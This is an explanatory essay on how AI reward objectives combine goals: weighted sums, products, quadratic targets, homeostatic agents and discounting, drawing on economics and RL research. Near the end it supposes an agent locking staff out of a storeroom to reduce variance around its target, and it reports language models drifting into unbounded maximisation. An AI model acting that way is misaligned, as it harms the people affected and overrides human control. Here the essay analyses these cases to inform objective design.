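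The transformation also lets helpfulness compensate for any loss of harmlessness, although its name obscures this. With CRRA utility and γ of 1 or more, no finite gain elsewhere could make up for consumption falling to zero. Under the transformation, two points of helpfulness make up for each point of harmlessness below the threshold, however low the score falls. Someone who thinks some answers are too dangerous to give, however helpful, would have to replace this trade-off with a veto.

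## Adding separate goals into one total

The Inada Reward Transformation bends a score before adding it to the others, but it still adds. Adding has consequences of its own, because it makes the value of doing better on one goal independent of how well the system does on the rest. Economists call this *additive separability*. A utility function for n goods is additively separable if it has the form

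U = v₁(q₁) + v₂(q₂) + … + vₙ(qₙ)

where each q is the quantity of a good and each v can be any curve. The weighted sum 2a + b is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Additive separability is a fair description of how people value apples and umbrellas. It is a bad description of left and right shoes, since a left shoe is worth little without a right one.

### Fewer numbers to estimate

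Economists use *elasticities* to measure how purchases respond to income and prices. An income elasticity of 0.5 means that people buy 0.5 per cent more of a good when their income rises by 1 per cent. With 37 goods there are 1,369 price elasticities, because every price can affect purchases of every good. The general theory of consumer choice links many of them but still leaves 666 to estimate, which is far too many for a couple of decades of data. If utility is additive, economists can calculate them all from the income elasticities, the share of spending on each good, and one more number.

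In 1954, Richard Stone used an additive model, the linear expenditure system, and many others followed. Houthakker's *Additive Preferences* (1960) worked out what additivity implies for elasticities. Deaton's *A Reconsideration of the Empirical Implications of Additive Preferences* (1974) showed that one of those implications is very hard to believe.

A shopper who gets the most utility from a budget buys each good until its marginal utility equals its price multiplied by λ, the marginal utility of money. Suppose λ falls by 2 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent, which was a typical estimate from additive models. The shopper then buys more of each good until its marginal utility has also fallen by 2 per cent. If instead the price of one minor item rises by 1 per cent, λ hardly changes, so the shopper buys less of the item until its marginal utility has risen by about 1 per cent. Under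 additivity, the item's marginal utility depends only on its own quantity, so both changes move the shopper along the same curve. The price rise therefore reduces purchases of the item by about half as much as the income rise increases them, and this ratio is about the same for every minor good.

Deaton called this Pigou's Law, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed it in 1910. Deaton tested it on British purchases of 37 goods between 1954 and 1970. When he estimated the income and price elasticities separately, they did not show the fixed ratio, and the correlation between them had the wrong sign. When he fitted the linear expenditure system to the same data, the elasticities fell almost exactly on a straight line. He admitted that the separate estimates were crude, but the straight line can only have come from the model.

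Rail travel shows how badly an additive model can fail. Fares were rising faster than other prices, and people travelled less by train even as they grew richer. The natural explanation is that travellers were sensitive to fares but not very sensitive to income. An additive model can't represent both. To fit the decline, it has to treat rail travel as something people buy less of as they get richer, and Pigou's Law then implies that they buy more of it when fares go up. The linear expenditure system produced this absurd result for almost a quarter of the 37 goods.

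Economists already had evidence against additivity, but they thought the evidence mostly concerned how one good's price affects purchases of another, which seldom matters much. Deaton argued that assuming additivity distorts the responses they most wanted to measure. He called the assumption "almost certain to be invalid in practice" and preferred flexible equations, even ones that no utility function could produce.

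### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

Additivity has a much better defence as a claim about what is good. Utilitarians had always added up people's well-being, but Bentham and Mill never really explained why the right operation was addition. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum from three premises:

- Each person's good satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a gamble is as good for them as the average utility of its outcomes.
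- Overall good satisfies the same axioms.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the *ex ante Pareto* principle.)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version of the proof that needs almost no mathematics. Take two people, Maya and Tom, and set each one's utility at 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. An outcome has utility 0.7 for Maya if it is as good for her as a 70 per cent chance of her best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of her worst. Suppose a policy would give Maya utility a and Tom utility b, and compare two ways of tossing a coin:

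| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Maya gets a, Tom gets b | both get 0 |
| Apart | Maya gets a, Tom gets 0 | Maya gets 0, Tom gets b |

Maya has an even chance of a or 0 either way, and Tom has an even chance of b or 0. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good overall. Let V be overall value, with V(0, 0) = 0. Averaging over heads and tails gives

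V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b)

Maya's utility is defined so that a utility of a is as good for her as a probability a of her best outcome. Tom is unaffected, so V(a, 0) equals a × V(1, 0). The same holds for Tom, and overall value is a weighted sum of the two utilities. The theorem doesn't set the weights, but they are equal if we also assume impartiality, meaning that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being.

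Anyone who cares about equality will probably object at the coin toss. Apart always leaves one person with nothing while the other does well, which Together never does. If that inequality matters, Together is better even though neither Maya nor Tom has a personal reason to prefer it, and the Pareto principle fails for gambles. I think how persuasive the theorem is depends mostly on how one reacts to this example.

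Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's theorem for the sake of argument but objected to what he concluded from it. The utilities in the proof come from attitudes to gambles, and no premise makes them equal to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units each have a total utility of 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have 3.2. A utilitarian should be indifferent, since total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the sum of utilities favours the equal split. The theorem is therefore compatible with giving priority to the worse off, as long as people are correspondingly cautious about gambles with their own well-being.

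Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that before decision theory nobody had a definite way to say that one gain in well-being was twice as large as another, so Harsanyi was free to supply one, and the dispute is largely about words. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) answer Sen by starting from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that are certain and extending it to gambles. Weymark (2005) grants in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that John Broome and Mathias Risse noticed a feature of expected utility theory that the original objection ignored, but he finds their answer insufficient.

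For someone designing a reward, it hardly matters who is right about the word "well-being". The theorem supports adding utilities only when they already reflect attitudes to risk, so it doesn't justify adding whatever scores a reward model produces.

The terms in an AI system's reward usually represent separate goals. Suppose a reward adds a fixed score for a correct answer to a fixed score for a short one. Half of one model's answers are correct and short, and the other half are wrong and long. Half of a second model's answers are correct but long, and the other half are short but wrong. Both models get the same average total, but users would prefer the first because brevity adds no value to a wrong answer.

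### Can one goal have absolute priority?

One axiom Harsanyi relied on is *continuity*. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that a gamble between A and C be better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when that chance is low enough.

Suppose a developer wants safety to have absolute priority over helpfulness. Let A be a helpful, harmless answer, B a refusal, and C an answer that helps someone build a weapon. The developer would choose B over any gamble that includes C, however small the chance of C, which violates continuity. No reward that a system maximises on average can express this ordering, because under any finite penalty for C, a small enough chance of C is outweighed by the reward for A. If the penalty is 1,000 times the reward, the system should answer whenever the chance of C is below about one in 1,000. Raising the penalty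 to a million times the reward only lowers that threshold to about one in a million.

When outcomes are certain and scores are bounded, a weighted sum can act as if one goal takes priority over another. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training search agents, adds a bonus for finding useful documents to a score for the final answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always beats a fully wrong one. But the bonus can outweigh smaller differences between answers. An answer that scores 0.6 with a full bonus gets 0.85 and beats an answer that scores 0.8 with none.

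Whether or not reason requires continuity, the axiom is used to define utility. An outcome's utility is the probability of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, that would make a gamble between the two exactly as good as the outcome itself. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists. Without it, the remaining axioms still allow orderly preferences, but representing them can take a list of numbers for each outcome, with the lists compared the way words are alphabetized.

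The usual objection to the axiom, which *Value and Unacceptable Risk* discusses, is that a well-off person can reasonably refuse any risk of losing everything to gain one more dollar. Defenders reply that taking the risk could be reasonable if it were small enough, say one in 10^1000. This doesn't answer the objection, because the axiom implies that refusing a small enough risk is unreasonable, not just that taking it is reasonable. Defenders also observe that people accept small risks of disaster all the time, but that doesn't show that refusing them would be unreasonable.

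In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson gives a stronger argument that applies to people who aim to maximise something that comes in degrees, such as lifetime income. If they accept continuity in easy cases, along with transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, they can't consistently refuse every small risk of catastrophe. Someone who regards a weapon as a different kind of loss from an unhelpful answer may not accept that aim.

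Absolute priority also has a practical problem. Nearly every answer carries some tiny chance of harm, and two answers almost never carry exactly the same chance, so a system that minimised the chance of harm first would almost never consider helpfulness. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that sums let helpfulness make up for violations of safety or privacy, and it suggests constraints as well as strict orderings. A limit on the chance of harm would let the system consider helpfulness among the answers below the limit, but somebody has to justify where the limit is set.

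### Is one number enough?

In 2021 this became a dispute about AI in general, when *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities could arise from maximising a reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness needs comparable abilities. The paper used a scalar reward, a single number at each step, which it said could represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

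Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums can't reach some good compromises and that a single number can't give one goal absolute priority over another. They also argued that an agent learns nothing about the separate goals if it sees only the total, so it has to learn again when its designers change their priorities. An agent that tracks each goal can switch almost at once. It can also explain which trade-off it made, or ask for help with an unfamiliar one. In their example, a factory system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production until a parrot gets loose. If the system recognises it doesn't know the right trade-off, it can shut down or call someone.

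The two papers partly address different questions. A simple reward might well produce abilities even if it is a terrible statement of what people want. Vamplew and colleagues' point about compromises is also a stronger objection to weighted sums than to single numbers in general, since a product of two scores is a single number too.

Even when separate goals can be combined into one total, a designer may not be able to split that total into fixed rewards for each step. For example, an assistant might help either Maya or Tom each day, and its designer might want to maximise the number of days Maya gets multiplied by the number Tom gets. Over two days, helping each person once gives 1 and helping the same person twice gives 0. The value of helping Tom on the second day depends on whom the assistant helped on the first, so no fixed reward for helping Tom will work.

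*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a goal satisfies the four axioms of expected utility theory, including continuity, a designer can always reward each step by how much it raises utility. However, calculating that reward may require the whole history. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the goal must also satisfy a fifth axiom about how preferences carry over from one time to another.

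Weighted sums remain the default way to combine rewards for language models. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes them as a standard approach to multiple rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) cites Kimi k1.5, whose developers added a weighted length reward to the other rewards.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that the weights often fail to do what designers expect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model, on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Length was much easier to learn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model broke the limit. They then paid the length reward only when the answer was also correct, which makes the total no longer additively separable. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the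 results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GRPO, a common algorithm, compares the total rewards of several answers to the same question. GDPO, which Liu and colleagues propose, compares the answers on each goal separately, then adds the results. With separate rewards, both algorithms left the model less accurate than it was before training. The conditional reward raised accuracy under both but also led to more long answers. On four other benchmarks, it changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points, so the gain on AIME is unusually large. Still, benchmarks aside, the conditional reward is easier to defend than the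 sum because nobody wants a short wrong answer.

### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a system has three options, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals. If the first goal has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the options' totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, either 10w or 10(1 − w) is at least 5, so the compromise option, (4, 4), never has the highest total. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0, 0 and 16, which selects the compromise. If the compromise scored (6, 6), adding the scores with equal weights would also select it.

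*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tests this in Deep-Sea Treasure, a simple game in which a submarine chooses between nearby treasure and richer treasure further away. A learner using weighted sums tried 11 sets of weights and still missed many of the best trade-offs. A method that keeps track of every trade-off that no other beats on both goals found most of them. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) criticises fixed weights in language models for the same reason and varies them during training.

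Passing over (4, 4) can be the right choice, though. A system that tosses a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both goals. If only long-run averages matter, the coin toss is the better policy. But if each attempt affects a different person, the coin toss leaves everyone with zero on one goal.

A designer who multiplies scores also has to decide whether to average them before or after multiplying. Averaging first gives the coin toss a score of 25, which is higher than the alternative's 16, but multiplying first gives it 0. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fairness requires averaging first. That seems right when the same people receive the benefits repeatedly, and wrong when each person gets only one attempt.

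### Products, logarithms and the person left with nothing

The product of people's utilities is called *Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of their utilities, so maximising one maximises the other. The sum of logarithms is still additively separable, but the slope of each term grows without limit as that person's utility approaches zero.

*Alpha-fairness*, which network engineers developed to divide capacity among users, generalises this. It adds up the CRRA utility of each person's share, with α in place of γ, so the curvature applies to differences between people instead of risks to one person. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the objective becomes a plain sum as α approaches 0, equals Nash welfare at α = 1, and depends only on the worst-off person's share as α grows without limit.

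In growth theory, the infinite slope at zero was mostly a way to avoid corner solutions. Here it expresses a moral objection that many people have to the corner solution itself, which leaves someone with nothing when there is something to share.

Multiplying scores also spares designers from deciding how many units of one goal are worth a unit of another, because doubling every option's score on one goal doesn't change which option wins. But designers still need a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every score in the example changes the products to 200, 200 and 196, so the compromise loses. Zero has an obvious meaning for food or bandwidth, but not for the scores of a reward model trained from comparisons.

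Products are also harder to optimise. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that even finding a nearly optimal policy for expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in problems small enough to write out as a table, though their approximate method achieved higher Nash welfare than weighted sums did. Noisy estimates also introduce bias. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so if someone's true average is 0.5 but estimates come out at 0.25 or 0.75 equally often, the estimated slope averages 2.67 instead of 2. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a correction for this bias. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several nonlinear formulas with good theoretical properties failed in practice. Ease of training is therefore a reason to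 use a weighted sum, though it becomes a weaker one as methods for optimising the alternatives improve.

Multiplying utilities has moral drawbacks in extreme cases. The product ranks (0.01, 0.01) above (0, 1000) because 0.0001 is more than 0, so two people with almost nothing count as better off than one with nothing and one with plenty. With a million people, one person at zero would outweigh any benefit to all the others. If someone gets zero whatever happens, every option ties, including (0, 1) and (0, 1000).

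The veto comes from the infinite loss at zero, so, as with CRRA utility under risk, it appears only when α is 1 or more. With α = 0.5, alpha-fairness would still give everyone a share of a divisible budget, but it ranks (0, 1000) above (0.01, 0.01), with totals of 63 and 0.4.

Programmers often remove the veto without discussing it. *TriAlign* (2026), a method for training language models to serve different social groups, adds a small constant to each group's reward for numerical stability, then multiplies the results. If the constant is 0.001, (0.01, 0.01) scores 0.00012 and (0, 1000) scores about 1, so the ranking reverses. The constant would have to be below about one ten-millionth to preserve the original order, so a number chosen for numerical stability can determine how much one person's destitution counts. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* also adds a constant, and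 its mathematical guarantee weakens as the constant shrinks.

The generalised Gini function, which Weymark proposed in 1981 and *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* uses, favours the worse off without an infinite slope. It sorts the scores and gives the lowest the largest weight. Here are the results with weights of 0.8 on the lower score and 0.2 on the higher:

| Option | Average | Product | Generalised Gini |
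|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1000) | 500 | 0 | 200 |

The Gini function ranks the compromise highest among the original three options and ranks (0, 1000) above (0.01, 0.01). Adding 10 to every score does not change its ranking. However, it does not guarantee that everyone ends up with something, and designers have to state explicitly how much more the worse-off person counts.

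## Squared losses and target values

Whether a designer adds scores or multiplies them, a higher score on one goal normally counts as an improvement. For many quantities that is wrong, because a room can be too warm and a dose can be too large. The commonest way to write an objective with a target t is to penalise the squared distance from it:

loss = (x − t)²

Under a squared loss, missing the target by 1 gives a loss of 1, missing by 2 gives a loss of 4, and missing by 10 gives a loss of 100. Objectives built from such terms are *quadratic*.

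Their main attraction is that the slope, 2(x − t), is a straight line. Suppose a room is y degrees away from its target, and changing the temperature by u degrees costs r·u². The best u minimises (y + u)² + r·u². Setting the slope to zero gives

u = −y/(1 + r)

With r = 1, the thermostat should correct half of any deviation, whether it is one degree or twenty. If the penalty on the deviation were a fourth power, the best u would solve a cubic equation, and the fraction to correct would depend on the size of the deviation.

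### When a planner can ignore uncertainty

Squares also simplify decisions about an uncertain x. Let m be its average. Since x − t = (x − m) + (m − t),

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

The average of x − m is zero, so the middle term disappears on average:

expected loss = variance of x + (m − t)²

If the planner's action changes the mean m of x but not its variance, the variance adds the same amount to the expected loss whichever action the planner takes, so the best action is the same as if x were certain to equal m. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 proved it for decisions over many periods, provided that actions and past conditions affect the future linearly.

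In an example from QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Certainty Equivalence*, a deviation y shrinks to 0.9y each period, the planner adds u, and a random shock arrives. The reward is −(y² + u²), and the discount factor is 0.95. The best rule is u = −0.525y, whether the shocks have a standard deviation of 0 or 3. Larger shocks lower the total reward, but the planner should not respond to them in advance.

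Certainty equivalence fails if the action affects the variance. Suppose a doctor wants a drug to have an effect of 10 units. Each unit of the dose produces one unit of effect on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across patients. A dose of d then has an expected squared loss of 0.25d² + (d − 10)², so the best dose is 8, whereas it would be 10 if the doctor knew that every patient would have the average response.

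The theorem also assumes that the planner knows how the system works. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, consider a planner who doesn't trust the model. This planner can still separate forecasting from optimising, but has to use pessimistic forecasts, as if an opponent had chosen the model's errors. The size of the shocks then does affect the decision rule.

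### From a paint factory to the central bank

Much of this work began at a Pittsburgh paint factory in the 1950s. The US Office of Naval Research paid a team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology to study production planning, as Klein recounts in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*. Simon, Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth worked with the factory, which had to choose its output, workforce and stocks each month without knowing how much paint customers would buy. A middle manager had to be able to apply the result with a desk calculator, and the factory lacked the data to estimate a full probability distribution for demand.

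With quadratic costs, a forecast of average demand was enough. Simon arrived at the quadratic form partly by working backwards from equations he knew how to solve. In a 1955 memorandum, he, Holt and Modigliani wrote that this form greatly simplified the problem "at a relatively small cost in accuracy".

They also argued that costs should be U-shaped, because too much stock costs money to store and too little leads to delayed orders and extra machine set-ups. This is a reason to have a target, but it doesn't show that both sides of the U are equally steep. The team calculated that its rule would have cut the factory's costs by 8.5 per cent a year. Setting up the rule took three hours of calculation, and each monthly decision took five minutes.

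Control engineers also combined linear systems with squared losses to keep spacecraft on course. Cherrier, drawing on the historian Pedro Duarte, reports that quadratic functions were common in engineering and management from the 1950s and that economists have used them to represent central banks' objectives since the 1960s. Holt (1962) applied the linear decision rule to stabilising a national economy. Monetary economics therefore took the quadratic objective from other fields, although some economists had helped develop it for factories.

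Monetary economists usually say they adopted the squared loss because it made complicated models easy to solve. Duarte (2009), in *A Feasible and Objective Concept of Optimal Monetary Policy*, argues that it also gave them an objective way to discuss which policy was best. Economists who disagreed about interest rates could still score them with the same formula.

Cherrier notes that Lucas and Sargent cited the limits of "today's computer technology" when they defended linear models in 1979. Computers have since become far cheaper, but economists still often judge monetary policy by squared deviations. This could be a tractability trap, though Duarte's account suggests another reason to keep the formula, since a shared standard remains useful after those limits are gone.

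A typical central bank objective adds the squared gap between inflation and its target to the squared gap between output and its sustainable level. With a 2 per cent inflation target, it penalizes inflation of zero as much as inflation of 4 per cent. It also penalizes output 2 per cent too low as much as output 2 per cent too high, even though only the first is likely to put people out of work. Roger Waud studied policymakers with asymmetric preferences in the 1970s, but the symmetric version is easier to use.

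### What goes wrong when the target is wealth

Economists objected much more strongly to quadratic utility for people's wealth than to squared losses for central banks, which do have inflation targets. Quadratic utility implies that someone can have too much money. If utility is −(b − w)², where w is wealth, it peaks at w = b, and every dollar after that makes the person worse off. This is hard to believe, because people could give away money they didn't want.

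An economist can avoid that problem by setting b higher than anyone's wealth, but risk aversion still rises with wealth below the peak, which is another problem. In the 1960s, John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow developed a measure of how strongly someone dislikes risk, −u″(w)/u′(w), which captures how fast marginal utility is falling at a given level of wealth (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013, *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*). For quadratic utility it equals 1/(b − w), which increases with w. Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964) treats the opposite pattern, risk aversion that falls with wealth, as a natural one to study.

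Consider an even chance of winning or losing $10,000. This is how much people with two levels of wealth would pay to avoid it, if the quadratic curve peaks at $100,000:

| Wealth | Quadratic utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $620 | $2,680 |
| $80,000 | $2,360 | $630 |

With quadratic utility, the richer person pays almost four times as much as the poorer one to avoid the same gamble, even though they can more easily afford to lose. Economists commonly use the CRRA family instead. With logarithmic utility, which belongs to that family, the richer person pays less, which is more plausible.

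Quadratic utility also implies that people never save more just because their income has become less certain. Hansen and Sargent note that economists studying this kind of saving start from the quadratic case and add curvature to marginal utility.

Because expected quadratic utility depends only on the mean and the variance, it suits the investment theory that Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, which compares portfolios by those two numbers. In 1969 the insurance theorist Karl Borch argued that nobody could rationally choose this way. Johnstone and Lindley think Borch's conclusion was too strong, but they illustrate the problem with two lottery tickets:

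- Ticket A has an even chance of paying 25 or losing 5.
- Ticket B has an even chance of paying 45 or losing 5.

Ticket B is obviously better, but its variance is also higher (625 instead of 225), so someone who looks only at means and variances could consider the tickets equally good. Under quadratic utility with a peak at 35, the tickets are equally good, because 45 is as far above the peak as 25 is below it.

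A symmetric loss can be dangerous even when exceeding the target does harm. Under a squared loss, a dose of insulin two units too high counts the same as one two units too low, although the overdose may be much more dangerous. Suppose a patient needs either 8 or 12 units, with equal probability. The expected squared loss is lowest at 10. If overdoses count three times as much, the loss to minimise is 3(d − 8)² + (12 − d)², and the best dose is 9. If the doctor knew that the patient needed 10 units, the best dose would be 10 under either loss. Under the asymmetric loss, uncertainty is therefore itself a reason to give less, which certainty equivalence rules out.

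### Squared effort in robotics

In AI, squares often appear as a charge for effort. OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, includes a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. At each step its standard reward is

reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²)

where each a is the command sent to one of six joints, between −1 and 1. Using every joint at full strength costs 0.6, which is as bad as running 0.6 metres per second more slowly. The square favours spreading effort out. One joint at full strength costs 0.1, but two joints at half strength cost only 0.05 in total.

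This form probably came from control engineering, and for real robots it has some physical basis. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat it wastes is proportional to the square of the current. Squared torque is therefore a reasonable, if crude, estimate of wasted energy, which an engineer could check by measuring how much the motor heats up. The weight of 0.1, which sets how much speed is worth a given amount of effort, does not come from physics.

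The economists' objections to quadratic utility barely apply here, because the target for effort is zero and nobody wants the robot to use more energy for its own sake. The speed term is linear and has no target, so running faster always improves the score. This suits a race but not a task that can be done too fast, such as carrying soup.

### Agents with set points

Some researchers give agents targets like those of animals. *Homeostasis* is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a healthy range. In Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's *homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning*, an action earns reward by moving the agent's internal state closer to a set point, so food is rewarding to a hungry agent but not to a full one. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) criticises earlier versions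 for treating homeostasis as an occasional event, and extends the method so that the agent regulates itself continuously.

An agent's needs may conflict. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) puts agents on a grid with several resources and a fixed set point for each. The agents see only the squares around them and must learn in a single run of 30,000 steps while their internal supplies run down. Dividing the agent into modules helped, which fits the argument of Vamplew and colleagues that a single total hides information an agent could use.

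Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, turned these ideas into safety tests. Their agents also live on a grid, and the eight main tests include:

- keeping food within a healthy range
- balancing food against drink, where plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other
- meeting both needs while collecting gold, which has no upper limit
- collecting both gold and silver instead of concentrating on one
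- eating slowly enough for the food supply to grow back
- letting another agent use the only food source

The agent can observe its own internal levels. If a level falls below a lower threshold or rises above an upper one, the environment deducts points. There is no penalty between the thresholds, so the agent does not have to hit an exact number. The tests also record deficiency and excess separately, so a designer can make one count more than the other. Both features avoid problems with the squared loss, which penalizes any deviation from the target and weights deficiency and excess equally.

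Pihlakas and Pyykkö provided an agent that moves at random and another that follows handwritten rules as rough lower and upper bounds on performance. Neither learns, so their scores cannot show whether training on such objectives produces moderate behaviour.

A follow-up, *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), tested language models on simplified versions of similar tasks. The models understood the goals and often behaved sensibly for many steps, but then tended to ignore the targets or pursue one goal at the expense of the others. Some started to repeat their own earlier patterns of action. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta describe one of these failures as "defaulting" to unbounded maximisation.

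Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models did more than lose context, because their errors systematically resembled those of an agent maximising without limit. This is a worrying sign that stating a target may not be enough to get moderate behaviour. But the experiment tested whether models would follow a bounded goal they were given, not whether training them on bounded rewards would work. Newer models may also keep track of long tasks better than those available when the study first appeared in September 2025.

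Setting a healthy range doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes internal variables for things like energy and heat, each with a preferred range, and suggests that success at a task then may not be able to make up for severe internal instability. But if the agent simply added the penalty for overheating to its reward for the task, a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty.

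### Stopping at enough

Satiation is a defect in a model of how people value money, but it can be useful in an AI agent. Someone who asks an assistant to order 100 boxes does not want 1,000, so a target describes the task correctly. Pihlakas and Pyykkö hope that homeostatic goals will also make agents less greedy. They refer to Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, an imaginary creature that gets so much utility from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. A utilitarian would have no such reason to give everything to an agent whose reward peaks at a modest level.

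A squared loss also gives an agent a reason to undo any excess over its target. Suppose an agent aims to raise $1 million for a hospital, and donors give $1.2 million. Under a squared loss, the agent would do better by sending $200,000 back. A loss that penalises only the shortfall would give it no reason to do so. But for insulin, the penalty for going over is essential. The squared loss always treats an excess as harmful, so designers have to decide whether it is harmful or merely unnecessary.

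A target also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop working. Suppose an agent has to keep 100 boxes in a storeroom, but staff come and go, and the number of boxes averages 100 with a variance of 4. The expected squared loss is then 4. If locking the staff out would reduce the variance to 1, the agent's expected loss would fall by 3. Certainty equivalence doesn't apply, because the agent's action changes the variance.

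The target does limit how much the agent can gain. No plan can reduce the loss below zero, so even complete control of the storeroom is worth only 4 units, and a modest penalty for interfering with staff would be enough to deter the agent from seizing it. If the reward were the number of boxes, no fixed penalty would be enough, because the agent could always gain more by acquiring more boxes. But losses have no such limit. A one-in-10,000 chance of being 1,000 boxes off target counts as much as being 10 boxes off for certain, so an agent may take extreme measures to prevent an unlikely disaster.

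The form of the penalty on effort also affects when the agent should act. A squared penalty is almost zero for very small efforts, so the agent should respond to every deviation, however small. If the thermostat instead incurs a fixed penalty c for each degree by which it changes the temperature, it minimises (y + u)² + c·|u| and should do nothing when the deviation is less than c/2. Economists often chose their equations to avoid corner solutions like this one, but here it is what most people would want.

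*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes replacing optimisation with *satisficing*, as part of a broader argument against pursuing economic growth. Satisficing is Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Klein traces Simon's interest in such limits on rationality partly to the paint factory, where collecting and processing the information for an optimal decision had proved very demanding. A satisficing agent could leave the storeroom alone once the number of boxes was close enough to 100, but someone would still have to choose the margin.

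## Fixed discount rates

Most goals take time to achieve, so an objective must also specify how to compare rewards that arrive at different times. The usual method is *exponential discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a fixed discount factor β for each step of delay. With β = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. Economists often state a discount *rate* ρ instead, where β = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 3 per cent a year means a yearly factor of about 0.97.

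Discounting at a fixed rate is compound interest in reverse. Economists use it to describe how people save and to advise governments on long-term projects, but Paul Samuelson, whose 1937 paper made it standard, recommended it for neither purpose.

### Ramsey's objection

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He gave enjoyment the same weight at every date, and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and a product of weak imagination.

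Without discounting, a nation that lasts forever can have infinite total enjoyment under many different plans, so the totals can't show which plan is best. Ramsey got round this by assuming a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. That total can be finite if the nation reaches Bliss or approaches it fast enough. The best plan then follows a simple rule:

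saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − present utility

Ramsey illustrated this with a family that has £500 a year and a Bliss of 8 units. If it spends £200, it gets 3 units of utility, and another pound would add about a sixtieth of a unit. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because 300/60 equals 8 − 3. The family should therefore save 60 per cent of its income, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

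He also worked out what happens if people do discount, and explained why the rate must then be constant. Suppose people in 1928 discounted the first fifty years at a high rate and later years at a low one. They would compare enjoyment in 2000 with enjoyment in 2050 at the low rate, but people alive in 2000 would use the high one, so each generation would want to change the plan it inherited.

### Samuelson's by-product

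*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson's five-page paper was mainly about measuring how quickly marginal utility falls as income rises, and that he needed choices over time to do it.

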